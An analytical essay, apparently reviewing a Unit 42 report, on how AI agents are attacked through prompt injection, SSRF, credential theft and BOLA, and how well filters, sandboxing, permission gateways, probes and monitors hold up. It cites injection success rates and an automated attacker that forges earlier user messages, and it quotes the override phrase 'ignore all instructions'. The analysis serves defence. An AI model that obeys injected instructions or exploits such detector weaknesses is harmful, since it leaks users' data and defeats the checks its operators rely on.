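A content filter works outside the model, so it can block a request that the model would have obeyed. It works poorly when the text contains nothing obviously hostile. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two versions of Meta's injection detector, Prompt Guard, on 8,400 emails. Half falsely claimed that someone had authorised the assistant to act, and the other half made a neutral request. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

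This is a harsh test for software trained to spot phrases such as "ignore all instructions", because none of the emails contained such phrases. But attackers can leave them out too. In the attack on the private server, the only suspicious part of the request is the address.

Unit 42 promises to analyse the "effectiveness and limitations" of its defences, but it publishes no measurements of how many attacks its reinforced instructions or any of its filters would stop, or of how many ordinary requests a filter would block by mistake.

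### Input checks and sandboxing

Unit 42 recommends treating every tool input as untrusted, even when the agent calling the tool seems harmless. It advises checking each input's type, format and range, and filtering special characters. These checks help prevent SQL injection, but parameterised queries are more dependable because they don't rely on spotting dangerous characters.

The same checks are poorly suited to stopping the private server attack, because a private address is well-formed. The web reader also needs a rule about where it may connect. That rule must cover redirects, which CrewAI's own address check did not cover at first.

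For the code interpreter, Unit 42 recommends a longer list of restrictions:

- allow connections only to necessary domains, and block the metadata service and private addresses;
- avoid mounting broad directories, and keep temporary files in memory;
- remove unneeded Linux privileges and block risky system calls;
- limit processor time and memory.

Only the network and directory rules would have stopped the two attacks on the interpreter, so a developer could follow most of this list and still have the cloud token stolen. Both attacks used access that the container already had, while the rules on privileges and system calls mainly make it harder to break out of the container.

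### Why scanning doesn't remove BOLA

Unit 42 lists only scanning as a defence against BOLA, and recommends three kinds. Static analysis examines the tool's source code, dynamic analysis tests the tool while it runs, and composition analysis looks for third-party components with known flaws. Composition analysis is unlikely to help because the developer wrote the faulty function.

A static scanner might flag a function that fetches a record by number without using the requester's identity. But it could not easily distinguish a mistake from a harmless function with the same structure, such as one that looks up public share prices. A dynamic test gives clearer evidence. The tester logs in as one user, requests another user's transaction and sees whether it arrives. But the tester has to know that this request should fail.

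Even a successful scan only produces a warning, and the flaw remains until someone adds the missing ownership check to the backend. Unit 42 identifies insufficient access control in the backend as the root cause. It recommends strict access controls on tools in its key findings but omits them from its list of defences for this attack. A developer who relied on that list could run a scan, get no warning and leave every user's transactions exposed.

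### Limits that hold when the model is deceived

Instructions and filters work only if a model or a detector recognises that something is wrong. Other controls don't depend on this, and a model that follows a malicious prompt can't undo them. They include blocking the metadata service, keeping secrets out of the mounted directory, giving the service account few permissions and checking ownership in the backend.

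AI browsers, which act on web pages for their users, often lack such limits. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) complained that people were giving authority to systems without "strong isolation or a clear permission model".

Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs for its job. Paul and Nandy used a gateway outside the prompts to control which tools each agent could call. The gateway stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on its own it reduced the success rate of injections through tool outputs only from 43% to 34%.

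The conversation theft is a case of this kind, because it needs only the news agent's web reader. A narrower rule, which Unit 42 does not suggest, might still stop it by letting the web reader open only addresses that the user typed or the search tool returned. The address carrying the stolen summary would be neither. The assistant could then no longer follow links between pages, but that seems a small loss for a tool that summarises news.

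### Do layers multiply?

Unit 42 recommends combining defences so that one can catch what another misses. The benefit of adding a filter depends on how well it stops the attacks that get past the agent's instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions and the filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

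Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a relevant test in which the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan tested several Claude models with and without "probes", which inspect tool-call results for injected instructions. All the models in the table reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Share of successes remaining |
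|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

If the probes failed independently of the models, the remaining share should be about the same in every row. At Opus 5's rate, Sonnet 5 would have ended near 4%, but it ended near 16%. The probes also seem to miss most of the attacks that beat the most resistant model. Alternatively, the probes may work less well with Sonnet 5.

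One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that passes dangerous cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a request the older model handled. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have been easier cases. The classifier may therefore have made the system easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

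Paul and Nandy give stronger support for layering defences. They combined tool permissions with signed messages between agents, checks on everything entering or leaving an agent, and a detector for unusual communication. They report that overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results for the individual kinds of attack average about 3.2%, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the drop is large either way. They used a fixed set of attacks on older models such as GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better.

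### How well do current models resist injection?

Models have become much harder to hijack since Unit 42's test. In late 2025, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks submitted to the public competitions that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that these attacks had a 0.1% success rate against Fable 5.1 on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

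These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. The figures are also for September's models. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

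A model that resists attacks well in one setting can do badly in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 5 showed the reverse pattern. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Gray Swan's coding attacker later beat the same model in about 91% of attempts.

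That attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic reasonably calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers seldom know their target so well and repeated attempts may expose them. If an application's code is public, though, attackers could get closer to these test conditions by practising on their own copy.

Most of these tests use indirect injection, so they are mainly relevant to the conversation theft. For attacks by a user, the closest evidence is OpenAI's test of attempts to override a developer's instructions, which Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. That resistance helps only if the developer has written a rule forbidding the request, and it would not stop BOLA attacks.

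Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that better models can ever close the gap completely. Suppose someone emails to request a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have invented it. If the assistant can't check, it has the same information in both cases, so it will either pay some false claims or refuse some real ones.

They also built an automated attacker that kept rewriting its emails, often by forging an earlier message from the user. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails.

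The theoretical argument applies only to claims that the assistant can't verify, so the paper's title slightly overstates what the paper proves. Who owns a transaction, for example, can be verified in a database. When nothing in the system can check a claim, asking the user before acting is safer than relying on the model's guess.

### The case for purpose-built monitoring

Unit 42 concludes that general-purpose security is not enough on its own and that organisations "must adopt purpose-built solutions". It argues that agents combine the weaknesses of language models with those of ordinary software, choose their own actions, and are vulnerable to many different wordings of the same attack. Its example of a purpose-built solution is Palo Alto Networks' own Prisma AIRS, which it says can detect misused tools, tampering with an agent's memory, malicious code and leaked credentials, among other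 things, but it gives no test results. The only update noted on the article, made the day after publication, changed the product wording.

The evidence is better for the general idea than for this product. In Anthropic's browser test, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards, so it has a commercial interest too. University researchers Paul and Nandy found that their detector for unusual communication caught 84% of attacks that tried to spread through the orchestration agent.

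An assistant like Unit 42's does not strictly need a monitor. Five of the nine attacks have ordinary remedies: an address check, a directory without secrets, a blocked metadata service, a parameterised query and an authorization check. A developer can apply all five without buying an AI security product, and should do so before paying for a monitor. Monitoring is more useful against the conversation theft, where the agent uses a permitted tool on a public website and only the content of the request is wrong.
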